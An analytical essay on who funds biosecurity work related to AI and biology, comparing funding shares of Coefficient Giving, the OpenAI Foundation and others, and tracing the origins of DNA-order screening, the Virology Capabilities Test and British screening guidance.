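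A rule like Apollo's would have cost SecureBio $17.2 million for work that could save lives, but would not have stopped the payments for evaluations. If SecureBio refused those payments too, someone else would have to fund the tests. The European contract may partly do this. Once the VCT is part of the Commission's system, officials could run it on OpenAI's models at public expense and compare the scores with SecureBio's. They would still be using SecureBio's questions, and the comparison would not show whether SecureBio's wording had become too gentle. To check that, an independent reader would have to compare the full reports with the summaries and see whether SecureBio writes the same way about companies that don't pay it.

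## How concentrated the funding was, and how far 2026 changed it

Open Philanthropy provided about two-thirds of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's budget in 2017, but less than a quarter of NTI's income in 2022. Several new donors arrived in 2026, most of them connected to OpenAI or Anthropic. But Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew that year by far more than the new donors are known to have given in cash.

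### Coefficient Giving's total

Coefficient Giving's published total for biosecurity, over $260 million in more than 140 grants, is out of date. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $30 million for 2024, $65 million for 2025 and more than $150 million for 2026 by about September, which adds up to more than $245 million. Before 2024, Coefficient Giving gave about $60 million through its three largest grants to the Hopkins centre and its three largest known grants to NTI. The real total must therefore be above $300 million, and probably well above, since this leaves out dozens of other grants.

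The field was still small in 2024. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about as much for biosecurity that year as the FTX Future Fund had awarded in its first four months in 2022.

A few very large grants may explain much of the growth since then. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants of over $20 million for catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI, came in 2026. Coefficient has not said how many of them were for biosecurity, but five grants of that size would account for about two-thirds of the $150 million. Biosecurity is also a much smaller part of Coefficient's work on catastrophic risks than AI is. Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into those fields.

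### How to work out a funding share

A funding share is the fraction of an organisation's income in a given year that came from one funder. Multi-year grants are spread over the years they cover, so only the amount that falls in that year counts.

In January 2017, Open Philanthropy granted the Hopkins centre $16 million over three years, or $5.33 million a year. It expected the grant to raise the centre's annual budget to about $8 million, of which the grant would make up about 67%.

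Skipping either adjustment overstates Open Philanthropy's share. The whole $16 million is 200% of one year's budget. Dividing $5.33 million by the centre's old budget of $5.3 million would suggest that Open Philanthropy paid for everything, when the centre still had other funders.

The $8 million was a forecast, and it can't be checked against a tax return because the centre is part of Johns Hopkins University and doesn't file its own. Open Philanthropy's share was 59% if the centre spent $9 million in 2017, and 76% if it spent $7 million. The smaller grant from October 2016 would raise the share slightly.

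Open Philanthropy's next large grants to the centre averaged $6.7 million a year from 2019 and $3.3 million a year from 2023. The centre's budget by then is unclear. At $8 million a year, the grants would have equalled 84% and 42% of it, and any growth in the budget would lower those shares.

NTI does file a tax return, and 2022 is a convenient year to examine because two Open Philanthropy grants ran throughout it. The $8 million grant of February 2020 ran for three years, averaging about $2.67 million a year, and the $1.25 million grant of December 2021 ran for two, averaging $625,000 a year. Together they come to $3.29 million for 2022, or 23% of NTI's income that year, which Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* lists as about $14.1 million. The share is 21% with Good Ventures' lower figure for the 2020 grant.

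But both grants were for biosecurity, while the $14.1 million also paid for NTI's nuclear work. American tax returns do not break donations down by programme, so the biosecurity programme's income is unknown. Open Philanthropy would have provided 70% of it if the programme received a third of NTI's money, and 47% if it received half. Either way, Open Philanthropy provided a much larger share of the programme's income than of NTI's as a whole.

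A funder's share of a nonprofit's income can vary a lot depending on the year chosen. NTI took in $14.8 million in 2016 and $39.2 million in 2017, but spent only $14.9 million in 2017, according to InfluenceWatch's *Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)*. Large multi-year gifts probably caused the jump, because under American accounting rules nonprofits generally record an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it. A grant worth $2 million a year would have been 5% of NTI's income in 2017 but 13% of its spending. When income varies this much, it is usually better to calculate a grant's share from spending.

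| Organisation | Period | Funder | Rough share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins centre | 2017 | Open Philanthropy | 67% | Expected budget |
| NTI, including nuclear work | 2022 | Open Philanthropy | 21–23% | Income |
| SecureBio | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | 17–29% | Spending |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | To mid-2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About 67% | Recorded gifts only |
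| RAND | 2020–2024 | Good Ventures | Almost 80% | Recorded grants, not total income |

For SecureBio, the lower figure counts a third of the November 2022 grant. The higher figure adds all of the $340,000 early-warning grant, awarded in August 2023, on the assumption that SecureBio spent it before the end of that year.

Open Philanthropy was therefore the main funder of some of these bodies and one of several at others.

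Relying heavily on one funder is also more dangerous for some organisations than for others. In 2024, NTI spent $6.4 million more than it took in but still had $76.4 million after subtracting its debts, according to Impala's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, another summary of its filings. That is enough for nearly three years of spending, although donors may have tied some of it to particular uses. NTI could lose a funder that provided a quarter of its income and have time to look for another. IBBIS, by contrast, warned that it would have to stop most work on its screening software within months.

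### How the totals can mislead

Regranting makes it easy to count the same dollars twice, as with the $4.9 million Open Philanthropy gave the Good Forever Foundation to pass on. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy also publish separate lists that often contain the same grants.

Anonymous donors, such as those who contribute to Sentinel Bio's pooled money, can make the field's funding look more or less concentrated than it is. Coefficient now also passes on other people's money, so its share of a nonprofit's income may differ from the share that came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

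Some of the money is hard to find because it went to a group inside a larger institution. Open Philanthropy recommended a $264,000 gift to the MIT Media Lab for Sculpting Evolution, Kevin Esvelt's research group. Someone who searched only for SecureBio, the nonprofit Esvelt co-founded, would miss the gift, and it would not be visible in MIT's accounts.

Much biosecurity money also has nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* list includes $50,400 to a publisher for open articles on biosafety, $7,500 for a networking event, and a grant for research on food production. The list also leaves out grants on AI and biology that Open Philanthropy filed under AI. Coefficient has not published a total for AI and biology together, so the $150 million for 2026 is only a rough guide.

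### Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals

Coefficient Giving announced an open call for biosecurity projects on 1 April 2026. Its team wanted to "spend more and spend faster". Anyone could apply by 11 May with a description of up to 500 words.

Coefficient Giving's team expected to award more than $100 million in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2026). It had awarded more than $150 million by about September, but it is unclear how much went to people who had responded to the request.

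An open call could reach people Coefficient's staff would not have met, although FTX's 2022 open call had only limited success at this.

The call covered far more than AI. It included stockpiles of masks, ways to clean indoor air, and warnings about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. For projects on AI and biology, Coefficient mainly wanted two things: evaluations convincing enough that a bad result would clearly force someone to act, and safeguards that keep working as AI improves. Its examples included:

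- tests of whether AI can help experts, rather than beginners, create new dangerous pathogens;
- an organisation that regularly tries to get past AI companies' protections against misuse;
- studies of how quickly models that anyone can download are catching up on bioweapon skills.

Coefficient put sequencing-based detection of unknown pathogens outside its core priorities and warned applicants that it was much less likely to fund such work. A few months later, the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million for that kind of work. This is the clearest case of a second large donor funding something that the field's largest funder had made a lower priority. However, Coefficient had supported SecureBio's detection programme as recently as 2025 and may treat existing grantees differently from new applicants.

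Coefficient also changed how it approves grants. A typical grant in its AI and biosecurity work now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Faster decisions help small nonprofits that can't wait six months for an answer, but fewer people are now in a position to catch an investigator's mistake.

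Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations to bring it bigger plans and sees helping to create organisations it thinks are missing as part of its job. If its biosecurity staff do this often, they will have more influence over the field's direction than they did when they left most details to grantees.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation was the largest new donor of 2026. Its biosecurity money comes from its AI Resilience programme. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme.

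Only part of the $130 million is for biosecurity. The programme also covers cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, and Zaremba did not divide the total among the four areas. An even split would give biosecurity about $32.5 million, half of what Coefficient gave in 2025. The SecureBio grant is probably part of the total, and would alone make up 13% of it. It is unclear who else has received biosecurity money from the foundation.

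The foundation wants to detect outbreaks earlier, improve protective equipment, air cleaning and medicines, and make it harder for attackers to get expertise, equipment and materials. It prefers defences that work against any pathogen, because AI could help people create many different ones. Coefficient's call includes most of the same ideas, although the foundation emphasises detection more. The two funders could easily end up supporting many of the same groups.

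The OpenAI Foundation could soon be a much larger funder in this field than Coefficient. It expected to invest over $1 billion across its programmes within a year, and eventually $25 billion in AI resilience and disease research. If only 1% of the $25 billion went to biosecurity, that would be $250 million. These are plans, and the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on the stake's value.

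The two funders are also connected by Jacob Trefethen, who left Coefficient to become the OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences and curing diseases. At Coefficient, he was a managing director for global health and oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants. His programme at the OpenAI Foundation has announced $100 million in initial grants, focused on Alzheimer's disease, and another $125 million or more for public scientific data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives examples such as data for personalised cancer vaccines and for predicting how the body absorbs new drugs.

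Trefethen's move is only weak evidence that Coefficient's ideas about biosecurity are shaping the foundation's grants, because Trefethen worked on global health at Coefficient and biosecurity belongs to a different programme at the foundation. Zaremba did thank Trefethen, along with Yonadav Shavit and more than a dozen others, for help with the post on AI resilience. Shavit, who held the early conversations with SecureBio, has a much more direct connection to the foundation's biosecurity grants.

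### OpenAI's grant to NTI

OpenAI, the company, separately made a much smaller gift. On 17 August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 applications and promised them a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. One of the projects belongs to NTI's biosecurity programme, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

NTI will study whether people in different countries can legally share information about what AI models can do in biology, the resulting risks and the ways to reduce them. It will then design a basic system for sharing that information. The projects last six months, and the groups will report their results in 2027.

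Hayley Severance of NTI said that laws differ between countries, so AI developers and biosecurity experts may not know what they are allowed to tell each other. NTI plans to use its credits to label information so it can analyse more (Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*).

NTI's share of the money is not public. An equal split would give it about $71,000, or 0.4% of its 2024 income. If OpenAI meant $1 million in credits for all the projects together, an equal share of the credits would also be worth at most about $71,000. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported the $1 million as a combined total. Scientific American wrote that each recipient could get up to $1 million in credits, which is probably a mistake.

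A sum this small gives OpenAI very little financial power over NTI. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, because it would benefit from knowing what it can share without breaking the law. But governments and rival companies would benefit too, and applicants proposed their own projects.

OpenAI has put more money into companies. In November 2025 it led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a start-up that works on defences against AI-enabled biological weapons. It had backed another biosecurity company, Valthos, a month earlier, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). These sums do not belong in a total of grants, because OpenAI may profit from its investments and the $15 million includes other investors' money.

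Coefficient Giving also invests in AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it adopted a standard practice of giving any shares it receives from them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest. This is meant to keep its work on AI policy credibly independent, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to AMF* (2026).

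### Hewlett's study at the University of Virginia

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation is the only new donor in 2026 with no obvious tie to an AI developer. On 12 September it gave $3.4 million to a team led by Stephen Turner at the University of Virginia. The team will test whether a model's score on a biology benchmark predicts what a person can do with the model's help.

Turner's team plans to recruit about 150 students in biology and related subjects and randomly assign them to use either a leading AI model or only a web search. The students will write laboratory instructions or fix faulty ones. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will score the instructions and try to carry them out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote them. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett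 Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

This design avoids the main weaknesses of the 2023 and 2024 chatbot studies, which did no laboratory work and had few or no participants using only the internet for comparison.

Studies with more participants can detect smaller differences. With 75 students in each group, the Virginia team would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). RAND, with only 12 teams in its main comparison, would have needed a difference of nearly two standard deviations for the same chance.

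The study's participants already know some biology, so it can't show what a complete beginner would manage. They will write the instructions but not carry them out, so the study also doesn't test the practical skill an attacker would need.

Hewlett is spending $3.4 million on a controlled experiment that neither an AI company nor Coefficient Giving is known to have funded, a kind of evidence that has been scarce in this field. If the Virginia team finds that high benchmark scores do not translate into better laboratory work, SecureBio's tests will be less useful as warnings. The opposite finding will be harder to dismiss as one that worried donors paid for.

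### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic employees intend to give away billions of dollars, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. It is unclear how much will go to biosecurity.

Nonprofits that remember FTX have reason to be careful about hiring based on such promises. Transformer points out that Anthropic has a real product and real revenue. Even if the company collapsed, nobody should be able to demand the return of gifts employees had made from honestly earned shares. But the shares could lose much of their value before employees sell or donate them.

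Coefficient Giving is expanding partly because it expects the AI boom to bring many new donors, a surge in philanthropy that Berger predicted in March 2026. It wants nonprofits to hire and plan now so that they can use the new money well, though it admits that nobody knows how much will come or when. If little arrives, those nonprofits will have larger budgets and depend on Coefficient more than before.

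### Whether the base widened

More donors were funding biosecurity by late 2026 than at any time since FTX collapsed, but Coefficient Giving was still giving much more than the newcomers. The size of the gap depends on what the OpenAI Foundation does with its $130 million. The table adds Hewlett's $3.4 million and about $71,000 for NTI to each of three possible figures for the foundation, and compares the totals with Coefficient's $150 million.

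| Biosecurity's part of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million | New donors' total | Coefficient Giving's share of the combined money |
|---|---|---|
| Only SecureBio's $17.2 million | $20.7 million | 88% |
| A quarter | $36 million | 81% |
| All of it | $133.5 million | 53% |

The last row is almost certainly wrong, because the foundation has named three other areas it wants to fund. Even if the row were right, Coefficient would have given more than half of the funding.

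These are not shares of all biosecurity funding. The table leaves out governments, and also Sentinel Bio, Founders Pledge and Anthropic's staff, whose 2026 totals are not public. It also excludes the credits and other support that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Including that support at its announced value of up to £200 million would make the two developers look bigger than Coefficient.

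The funding base therefore widened somewhat, and most of the new money came from people or bodies whose wealth depends on AI developers. Funding as a whole did not shift to the developers, because Coefficient's grants grew by at least $85 million between 2025 and 2026, about four times the amount in the table's first row.

The change can be much larger for a single organisation. SecureBio's plans suggest it will spend its OpenAI Foundation grant within a year. If it does, the grant will make up more than half of its income that year unless other donors and customers provide at least another $17.2 million.

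The donors could also run short of money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, and much of what Anthropic's employees have promised is presumably in Anthropic. Moskovitz's older funding is also partly exposed, because he gave his charity his Anthropic stake in 2025. A sharp fall in the value of AI companies would probably reduce all three sources just as nonprofits were relying on them to pay for larger staffs. Hewlett and the governments that fund this work would be less affected, but Hewlett has so far paid for only one study.

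## Did the funders or the nonprofits originate the safeguards?

DNA companies began checking orders for dangerous sequences about 15 years before Open Philanthropy made its first large biosecurity grants, so neither Open Philanthropy nor the nonprofits it supports originated the practice. AI companies' demand for biology tests helped bring about SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Several groups asked for rules like Britain's guidance on DNA orders, but the American government had issued similar guidance 14 years before Britain did.

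The case that funders originated most of the ideas is therefore weak. Their money was more plausibly necessary, especially for the free screening software, but how necessary it was depends on who else would have paid.

In the table below, "first donor money" means the earliest known grant that could have helped develop a safeguard, even if the donor had no such safeguard in mind.

| Safeguard | Idea | First donor money | Finished product | Adoption |
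|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by DNA companies | A DNA company, soon after September 2001 | Sloan Foundation, 2005 | Industry codes in November 2009, American guidance in 2010 | Companies with about 80% of world capacity, November 2009 |
| Common Mechanism | Open-source screening software suggested at a workshop, January 2010; NTI's working group proposed a shared tool, 2020 | Open Philanthropy, October 2017 | By early 2024 | Perhaps five users by autumn 2026 |
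| VCT | SecureBio researchers called for outside tests of AI models, 2023; work on the VCT, 2024 | Open Philanthropy, November 2022 | April 2025 | xAI acknowledged it in February 2025; five developers had cited SecureBio's tests by February 2026 |
| British guidance | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), June 2021, after the American guidance | Survival and Flourishing Fund, first half of 2021 | October 2024 | Voluntary; ministers to decide by July 2027 whether to make it compulsory |

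### How DNA screening began

Blue Heron Biotechnology, which opened near Seattle in 2001, was one of the first DNA companies to take precautions. At first it only checked that its customers were genuine. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, it started checking the DNA as well, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* (2010). Its software, Blackwatch, compared each order with the sequences of viruses and bacteria that cause disease. When it found a close match, a company expert looked into the customer and the purpose of the order.

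By early 2010 Blue Heron had found many orders for pathogen DNA but no customer with bad intentions. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. The laboratory probably wanted the DNA for a vaccine, and Blue Heron filled the order after reviewing it.

Many American and European suppliers were screening orders by the mid-2000s, though their methods varied and a few firms refused to. Screening got much more attention in 2006, when a reporter from The Guardian had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed an association to make their checks more consistent. They worked with the FBI, and from October 2007 companies had an agreed way to report suspicious orders. But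 the association depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

Five German companies formed another association in April 2007 and finished a code of conduct in November 2009. Two weeks later, Blue Heron and four other large suppliers announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with its own screening protocol. The consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put its members' share of the world's capacity at about 80%. The two sets of rules were nearly identical, but the German association had let any interested firm help draft its code, while the large suppliers wrote theirs in secret. Smaller firms worried that they would have no say in later changes.

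In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the American government set screening standards and make companies follow them. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, partly because they feared that compulsory rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage. They published a draft in November 2009, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued the final guidance in 2010.

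EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) dates the first screening efforts to the 2009 consortium and the 2010 guidance. Those dates are right for shared standards, but individual companies had started screening years earlier.

The Sloan Foundation funded a study of synthetic genomics in 2005, too late to have inspired Blue Heron but early enough to have influenced the guidance. The study's report came out ten months after the federal board made its recommendation, though the researchers may have discussed their ideas with officials before then.

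### Ideas from 2010 that donors later paid for

Under the draft American guidance, a company would flag an order if its closest match in a public database was a listed pathogen or toxin. The company would need to check only DNA longer than 200 letters. At a workshop in Washington in January 2010, critics called the 200-letter limit arbitrary and pointed out that the method would miss the SARS virus, which officials had kept off the list to avoid hindering research.

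Some people at the workshop suggested open-source screening software, which scientists anywhere could inspect and update. The German association was already preparing a database of what the genes in each pathogen do, so that companies could tell dangerous genes from harmless ones. It was also considering sending suppliers fake orders to see whether they noticed.

These proposals closely resemble projects that donors funded more than a decade later. The Common Mechanism is an open-source screening program, the IBBIS consortium classifies sequences by how dangerous they are, and Sentinel Bio helped pay for undercover orders. The later groups may have adopted the old plans or developed the same ideas independently, but the ideas were public long before Open Philanthropy entered the field.

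The industry's associations had little money or staff to carry out ideas for safeguards, and companies had limited reasons to build tools for others. A 2010 article in Issues in Science and Technology predicted that market pressure would do much to make suppliers screen, because screening was cheap compared with their other costs and large customers such as AstraZeneca already insisted on it. But as the price of DNA fell, screening became relatively more expensive.

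Large companies kept screening without any known help from philanthropy. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2018) announced an updated protocol that January. Donors therefore contributed free tools that smaller companies and companies in other countries could use, rather than screening in general.

Open Philanthropy began funding NTI's biosecurity programme in October 2017, before NTI's working group proposed the Common Mechanism in 2020. The grant's planned projects did not include screening software, but some of the money was for staff and new ideas, so Open Philanthropy may have funded the proposal without asking for it.

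The direction came mainly from NTI and the experts it brought together. SecureDNA, the other free tool, was likewise its developers' own design.

### Where the Virology Capabilities Test came from

In 2023 Soice and colleagues, two of whom worked with SecureBio, recommended that outside specialists test AI models before release. Anthropic also had biosecurity experts testing its models that year, so a developer and people at a nonprofit were interested in the general idea of expert testing before anyone wrote the VCT.

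Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, gives the companies a larger role. In his part of Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post about a change of leadership, he calls SecureBio's AI programme "a bootstrapped initiative in response to demand from frontier AI firms". This account fits the fact that SecureBio at first paid for the work from general funds. SecureBio has a reason to be polite about companies that pay it, but presenting the programme as its own idea would have been at least as flattering.

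Mueller met the biologist Seth Donoughe in February 2024 and soon decided that Donoughe should lead the programme. The virologist Jasper Götting joined that spring to help lead the VCT. The idea of testing models therefore came partly from the companies, but SecureBio and the scientists it worked with probably thought of asking about the practical problems of a virology laboratory.

The companies also helped to pay for the test. The Frontier Model Forum says it supported the VCT's development through the pooled AI Safety Fund, and Mueller confirms that the Forum helped, but neither gives the amount.

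Open Philanthropy's first grants for the VCT itself came in March 2025, after the researchers had sent their results to the main AI companies.

Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* how the companies responded. In February 2025, xAI published a draft risk policy that acknowledged the study and listed safeguards it might use for virology questions. OpenAI said it had added protections against biological misuse to its newest models. Anthropic included VCT results in its model reports but proposed no specific measures, and Google declined to comment.

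The link to the test is clearest for xAI, because its policy mentions the study. OpenAI had been working on biological risks for over a year and might have added its protections anyway.

Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found that by June 2025 the VCT was one of the three sets of biology questions that developers used most. The others were parts of LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

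Ho and Berg thought the VCT was substantially more informative. One part of LAB-Bench, for example, asks a model to find errors added to published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Donoughe and Götting commented on the analysis before publication, so it was not entirely independent of SecureBio. Still, the comparison suggests that without the VCT, developers would have had other, less useful tests.

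### The British guidance

The guidance on DNA orders has the weakest connection to Open Philanthropy. Its large grant to CLTR came three years after CLTR had asked for screening and ten months after CLTR's workshop for officials. Open Philanthropy's earlier support for an Oxford institute may have helped the 2021 proposal indirectly, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund can more plausibly be credited with keeping CLTR going at the time. Officials mostly directed the guidance, since they decided what it would contain and could refuse any advice. They were also necessary, because only the government could issue official guidance.

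### How to divide credit when several parties are necessary

Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given party. Suppose a screening tool requires one funder and one nonprofit, and neither could be replaced. If either were missing, there would be no tool, so each gets credit for the whole tool, and together they get credit for two tools when there is only one.

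The total counterfactual credit can also be too small. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so neither gets any counterfactual credit.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, though he admits his enthusiasm is "on the verge of partisanship". A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which the parties could join a project one at a time. In each order, credit goes to the party whose arrival makes the project possible. The parties' values always add up to the full credit for the project.

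With one funder and one nonprofit there are only two orders. Whoever arrives second completes the project, so each gets 1/2.

Now add a second funder who could have paid for the project just as well. There are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Who completes the project |
|---|---|
| Funder A, funder B, nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Funder B, funder A, nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Funder A, nonprofit, funder B | Nonprofit |
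| Funder B, nonprofit, funder A | Nonprofit |
| Nonprofit, funder A, funder B | Funder A |
| Nonprofit, funder B, funder A | Funder B |

The nonprofit completes the project in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3 of the credit. Each funder completes it in one order, so each gets 1/6. Either funder's counterfactual credit would be zero, because the other would have paid.

With one funder and two interchangeable nonprofits, the same steps give the funder 2/3 and each nonprofit 1/6, because whoever is harder to replace gets more. If any of five funders could have paid a single nonprofit, the nonprofit would get 5/6 and each funder 1/30.

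Oddly, Funder B gets 1/6 of the credit even if it gave no money, because it could have. The order of arrival is also imaginary, so having an idea ten years before anyone else gets no extra credit. The Shapley value can therefore help show who was necessary, but not who had the idea or chose the direction.

### Which case fits the evidence

The Common Mechanism probably comes closest to the case of one funder and one nonprofit. Open Philanthropy predicted in 2017 that NTI would find little other general support for biosecurity. If that prediction was right, Open Philanthropy and NTI each get half the credit. But by 2023 another funder, Founders Pledge, was willing to put $3 million into IBBIS.

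Nobody knows how likely it was in 2020 that some other donor would have paid for the tool. If the chance was 50%, averaging the cases with and without a second funder gives NTI about 58% of the credit, Open Philanthropy 33% and the other donor 8%. Open Philanthropy's share falls from 50% to 17% as the chance of another donor rises from zero to 100%.

It is also unclear whether NTI had a substitute. SecureDNA was another free screening system, so either group would have been enough if the aim was just to have one. If the two nonprofits were interchangeable and there were also two interchangeable funders, each of the four gets 1/4 of the credit. If Open Philanthropy was the only possible funder, its share rises to 2/3, but SecureDNA had at least three other donors, so that assumption doesn't fit its case.

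For SecureDNA, the shares depend heavily on the assumptions. If its developers needed all four of the donors they thank, the developers as a group would get 20% and each donor would get 20%, for a donor total of 80%. If any one of the donors could have covered the whole cost, the developers would get 80% and each donor 5%. The true shares are probably somewhere in between, because the donors supported different institutions. For example, the anonymous Chinese donor paid for work at Tsinghua University, which the others may not have wanted or been able to fund.

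The result also depends on how one counts the parties, and there is no obviously correct way to do so. Open Philanthropy's $890,000 grant for secure screening covered four research institutions. If the institutions count as one party and Open Philanthropy is the only funder, each side gets half the credit. If the four count separately and all were necessary, Open Philanthropy's share falls to 1/5. For a tool built by a single nonprofit, the funding side gets 2/3 of the credit if Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna count as one necessary party and the staff who chose the grant count as another.

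The VCT is better described as having several funders than a single one. AI companies wanted such tests and helped pay for this one through a pooled fund. SecureBio also had other donors for its general work. Open Philanthropy could probably have been replaced as a funder, although its steady support may have kept SecureBio's staff together. SecureBio was harder to replace because the alternative tests were weaker.

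The British guidance requires a different model, because the government had a veto. If officials would have written much the same guidance without outside advice, CLTR and its donors get no credit under either method. If officials needed advice but any of several groups could have given it, CLTR gets a small share of the credit, which it splits with its donors. CLTR probably deserves some credit for influencing the details, but these calculations leave that out because they only consider whether the guidance exists.

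Sempere also modelled Open Philanthropy. In one version, it could fund 250 of 500 possible projects, and ten smaller foundations could fund 20 each. Open Philanthropy had 56% of the money but got under 8% of the credit, because the smaller foundations could have paid for the best 200 projects. When it was the only funder and could support 450 projects, its share of the credit rose to 50%.

The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that every funder would pick the same projects. That assumption is doubtful for biosecurity in 2017, when Open Philanthropy thought hardly anyone was working explicitly on global catastrophic risks. A foundation that was not concerned about those risks would not have funded the same work, however much money it had.

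### What research on other foundations suggests

Sociologists have argued for decades about how foundations influence the movements they fund. In a 1986 study of the American civil rights movement, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert described a process they called channelling. Foundations tend to give to professional organisations with paid staff and moderate methods, so those organisations grow and others copy them, even if no funder asks for this. Elkind (2015) reviews this research in *How Foundations’ Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement*. Some scholars think professional organisations weaken a movement, while others, including Jenkins and Eckert, find that they can also protect its gains, for instance by checking that governments carry out new laws.

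In an example from the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation began funding civil rights groups in the late 1960s and gave its largest grants by far to two moderate organisations, the National Urban League and the NAACP. A Ford official at the time preferred "rational" and "constructive" programmes to "the man in the street".

This kind of channelling probably did not happen much in biosecurity. NTI and the Hopkins centre were already professional organisations full of scientists and former officials before Open Philanthropy began funding the field, and there was no mass movement for it to moderate.

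An earlier case involving the NAACP is more relevant. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Garland Fund offered the NAACP money to work on school segregation when the organization was short of cash. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the grant gradually shifted the NAACP's attention from racial violence to education, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy*. She calls this "movement capture."

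Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the Hopkins centre was similar in some ways. Part of it was for work on catastrophic risks, a subject that mattered more to the funder than to the centre. According to Open Philanthropy, the centre was also "open to receiving ongoing input" from the funder.

However, the centre could add this work without shrinking its usual programme. It planned to keep two-thirds of its new budget for that programme, which was about as much as its entire old budget. Open Philanthropy argued that much of the usual programme, such as disease surveillance, would also help against the worst pandemics. The grant probably changed the centre's priorities, but there is no sign that the centre gave up a cause it cared about more.

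Tim Bartley's 2007 study of forest certification is a closer comparison. Certification schemes label timber from well-managed forests so that buyers can choose it. Bartley found that foundations coordinated their grants to bring very different groups into regular contact around a shared project, a process he called field-building. The foundations supported moderate groups as well as some that used disruptive tactics, and the moderates could use the disruption to press for change.

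But the standards came from nonprofits, according to the funders' own account, the Ford Foundation's *Managing a Funder Collaborative*. The nonprofits had worked with forest managers, landowners and the timber industry to write guidelines before a group of grantmakers joined forces to promote certification in the United States.

DNA screening developed in a similar way. Companies worked out the basic method, and donors later paid for staff, shared standards and meetings between companies, scientists and officials. By Bartley's account, this funding was a real influence because a field needs more than a good idea. Funders can claim to have helped build the field, but not to have thought of the safeguard.

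Elkind examined 8,103 grants that five large American foundations made between 1990 and 2005, and interviewed foundation staff. The foundations supported women's groups that wanted population policy to put women's health and rights ahead of reducing birth rates. In 1994 delegates from 179 countries adopted much of the groups' programme at a United Nations conference in Cairo.

Besides giving money, the foundations introduced people to one another, pressed governments on the groups' behalf, hired activists as programme staff and helped the groups gain access to the UN's preparations for the conference. Elkind concluded that foundations were not the most important actors in the movement, but that their help at critical moments was instrumental to its success.

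Biosecurity may follow the same pattern, but it has had one dominant funder for most of the past decade. Several large foundations were active in population policy, and some that resisted the movement ended up helping it by accident. If biosecurity's dominant funder misjudges a proposal, the proposal's supporters have fewer other funders to approach.

### The case for crediting the funders

Open Philanthropy entered a field that most foundations had left, and it chose whom to support. Those decisions determined which experts had the time and staff to develop their ideas, and came before most of the safeguards that people now credit to nonprofits.

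Open Philanthropy chose which field to fund, but its published reasons for its early grants don't show that it chose the safeguards. Those reasons were about pandemics, policy research and people it trusted, not DNA software or tests for chatbots. Funders have a stronger claim to have directed recent projects. In 2026 Sentinel Bio, in its strategy, and Coefficient Giving, in its call for proposals, both named specific things they wanted. If those things appear in 2028, the funders will have a better claim to them than Open Philanthropy has to the Common Mechanism.

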